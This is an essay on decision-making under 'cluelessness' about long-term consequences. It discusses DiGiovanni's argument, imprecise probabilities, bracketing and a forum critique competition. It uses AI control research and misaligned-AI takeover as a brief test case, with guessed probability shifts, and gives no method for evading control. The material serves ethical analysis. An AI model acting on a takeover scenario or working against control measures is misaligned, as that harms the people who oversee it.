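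One reason the direction of the effect cannot be estimated is that the outcomes people can name each cover very different futures. "Misaligned AI takes over" includes both a universe filled with paperclips and one in which humans keep 1 percent of everything. Another reason is that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni puts these in a catch-all category, which a calculation has to include even though nobody can describe what is in it.

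A campaigner for the welfare of digital minds, for example, might discover that making people sympathise with AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. She should then wonder what other drawbacks she has missed, but it is unclear how much more pessimistic she should become, because the effects she knows about aren't a random sample. People who like to act may more easily notice reasons to act, and people in the same community tend to read and discuss the same things.

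DiGiovanni's main test case is AI control, research on ways to use AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. He sorts the long-term future by who shapes it: rogue AIs, benevolent humans, malevolent humans, or some other possibility. He guesses that control research could change the chance of a future shaped by rogue AIs by −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance of one shaped by benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1 points. If a future shaped by benevolent humans were worth 1,000 units and the others nothing, the research would be worth between −5 and +10 units. He admits that he made up the numbers, but argues that nobody has good grounds for a narrower range.

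An intervention can fail in two ways. Its intended outcome may not be an improvement. For instance, it is unclear whether humans who spread through space would do more good there than misaligned AIs would. The intervention may also cause other changes that matter as much as the intended outcome, as when better control methods make companies complacent. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni collects warnings about safety work by Karnofsky, Toner, Wiblin and Dai, and doubts that anyone can weigh these harms against the benefits without making an arbitrary choice. He adds that a project with none of the listed drawbacks may have others that nobody has found.

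Greaves and William MacAskill think his range is too wide. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

People also choose sensibly in everyday life without foreseeing everything. DiGiovanni replies that in those cases they either understand how their choices work or have succeeded in many similar cases, and that neither is true of attempts to improve the whole future. But *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that a question can be very hard without being beyond everyone's judgement, and that it is far too early to give up. DiGiovanni can accept that later research might help, and he invites readers to build a more detailed model in which the comparison has a clear result. Until someone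 does, people choosing today need some other way to decide.

### Relying on a single best estimate

Many people would choose one probability and maximise expected value. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees you a gain of $5.

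Anyone with a single probability for the event will want at least one of the bets. If your probability is instead a range from 30 to 70 percent, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50. Maximality then permits you to refuse the first bet and later the second, giving up a guaranteed $5. You can avoid this by planning both choices together, because taking both bets is better than refusing both at every probability. DiGiovanni says arguments of this kind assume that people must make each choice without regard to earlier ones, an assumption he finds less plausible than his own first premise.

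*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) objects that the single estimate is arbitrary, and argues that we don't always have to say whether one outcome is more likely than another. With a hundred times the leverage, the donor's campaign is worth +20 if she settles on a 51 percent chance of helping and −20 if she settles on 49 percent. Nothing in her evidence favours either figure, so her decision depends on which one she happens to choose. She may still have to pick one, but having to pick is not a reason to think the campaign does good.

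Another defence of the single estimate is that effects nobody has thought of should cancel, since nobody knows their direction. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered effect is also evidence about those still undiscovered, so they can't be assumed to balance exactly. A commenter on *Cluelessness* welcomed this answer because it would let people adjust their estimates in the direction the evidence pointed, but DiGiovanni said that the evidence points in several directions at once.

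Someone else in the discussion argued that none of this should change what anyone does. If DiGiovanni is right, no action is better than another. If he is wrong, the action with the best estimate is better, so people might as well take it. This argument works if a person cares only about total consequences. But suppose a safety campaigner believes that misleading the public would slightly improve the long-term future. If she is clueless about the long term, she has a clear reason not to do it, because it is dishonest. She has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that she isn't clueless, and the argument doesn't help her decide.

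### Ruling out some options

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays and Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges did not award any of an extra prize of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is limited evidence that his argument withstood the critiques.

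Thornley argues that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule out some options. Suppose you may take only one of Elga's two bets. Whatever the event's true probability, at least one bet is better than refusing both. Maximality still permits refusing, because neither bet is better than refusing on every probability. But the option of tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take rules out refusing, because it gives you an equal chance of winning $15 and losing $10, and so an expected gain of $2.50 on every probability.

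A donor might face a similar choice between two opposing campaigns where, whichever circumstances hold, one would do 15 units of good and the other 10 units of harm. She should then prefer tossing a coin between them to doing nothing. According to Thornley, she should also choose an option that is better than all the others on some admissible probability, if she can identify it.

One judge found the argument neat but thought that being the best option on one admissible probability was very weak support for choosing it. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best option on one such probability but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. The judge wouldn't let such weak support override other moral views, and also doubted that people could tell in practice which options were never the best.

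Magnus Vinding would replace the yes-or-no verdict with one that comes in degrees. Under maximality, a single admissible probability can change the verdict. A campaign worth between +0.1 and +8 is better than doing nothing, but if the lower limit falls to −0.1, the two become incomparable. One of Vinding's measures subtracts the midpoint of one option's range from the midpoint of the other's, then divides by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. A campaign worth between −2 and +8 has a midpoint of 3 and a half-width of 5, so it scores 0.6 against doing nothing, which is worth exactly 0. With a hundred times the leverage it still scores 0.6, because the midpoint and the half-width grow by the same factor.

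But the score is only as reliable as the ends of the range. If the lower end were −8, the campaign would score 0. A judge quoted in *Results* thought these limits were hopelessly vague in practice, so people might not even be able to say that one option was better to some degree.

### Actions that look good on many views

People who distrust their estimates may look for actions that many different views support. Bostrom, for example, thinks international peace and cooperation look good, and they would probably help whether the greatest danger came from AI, pandemics or nuclear war. *A case for ignoring unawareness* similarly recommends preferring simple, robust arguments.

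DiGiovanni replies that an argument's simplicity is a reason to rely on it only if simple arguments tend to be right about total consequences, and nobody has been able to check whether they are. Agreement among the known views is also weaker evidence if people tend to overlook the views that disagree. Even if everyone wants peace, a particular peace campaign might fail or provoke its opponents.

A commenter on *Cluelessness* considered possible harms from promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism, but doubted that they could outweigh the obvious benefits. This is a reasonable judgement about the harms people have listed, and anyone who trusts such judgements has better reason to promote these aims than nanotechnology. It isn't enough for someone who accepts DiGiovanni's third premise, because his catch-all also includes harms that nobody has listed.

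### Leaving the decision until later

If nobody can tell today what would help, people could save money and build skills until a clearly good opportunity comes along. *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this suggestion. One objection raised there, similar to Karnofsky's doubts about option value in policy, is that whoever controls the savings later may use them badly.

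Suppose a foundation's savings double before the founders' successors spend them. If the successors know no more than the founders did, the range of possible effects grows from −2 to +2 to −4 to +4, and waiting has only increased their leverage. Waiting helps if the successors learn enough to avoid the bad options and still want to avoid them. Bostrom's remedy partly avoids this objection, since he would first make people more able and willing to use power well, and then give them more of it. But someone still has to judge which programmes would make people wiser, and a programme that only made them more confident would do harm.

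### Setting unclear effects aside

Another approach, called bracketing, is to act only on the effects one isn't clueless about. A donor might know that mosquito nets will save children in the next few years but have no idea whether they will make the distant future better or worse. She sets the distant future aside and buys the nets. She could judge an AI safety project the same way, by its effects on people whose prospects she can estimate.

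One objection is that the effects she sets aside could be far larger than those she counts. She can answer that the effects she sets aside give her, on balance, no reason to choose either way, while the effects on the children give her a clear reason.

It is harder to say which effects she should set aside. Suppose option A will do 10 units of good in total among a thousand strangers, though she can't tell whether it would help or harm any particular one of them. Option B will certainly do 1 unit of good for Ann. She will choose A if she assesses the effects on the strangers as a group, because she then counts the 10 units. If she assesses the effect on each person separately, she sets every stranger aside and chooses B.

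An essay that shared second prize in the competition defends the second rule on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. If Ann has a complaint against A and nobody else has a clear complaint against either option, the essay argues, there is no reason to override hers. One judge became more sympathetic to this rule but doubted that anyone could use it to decide what to do. Mosquito nets seem to benefit some people in the distant future and harm others. Both groups have definite interests, so the donor can't set them aside under this rule, and she still can't say which group's interests weigh more.
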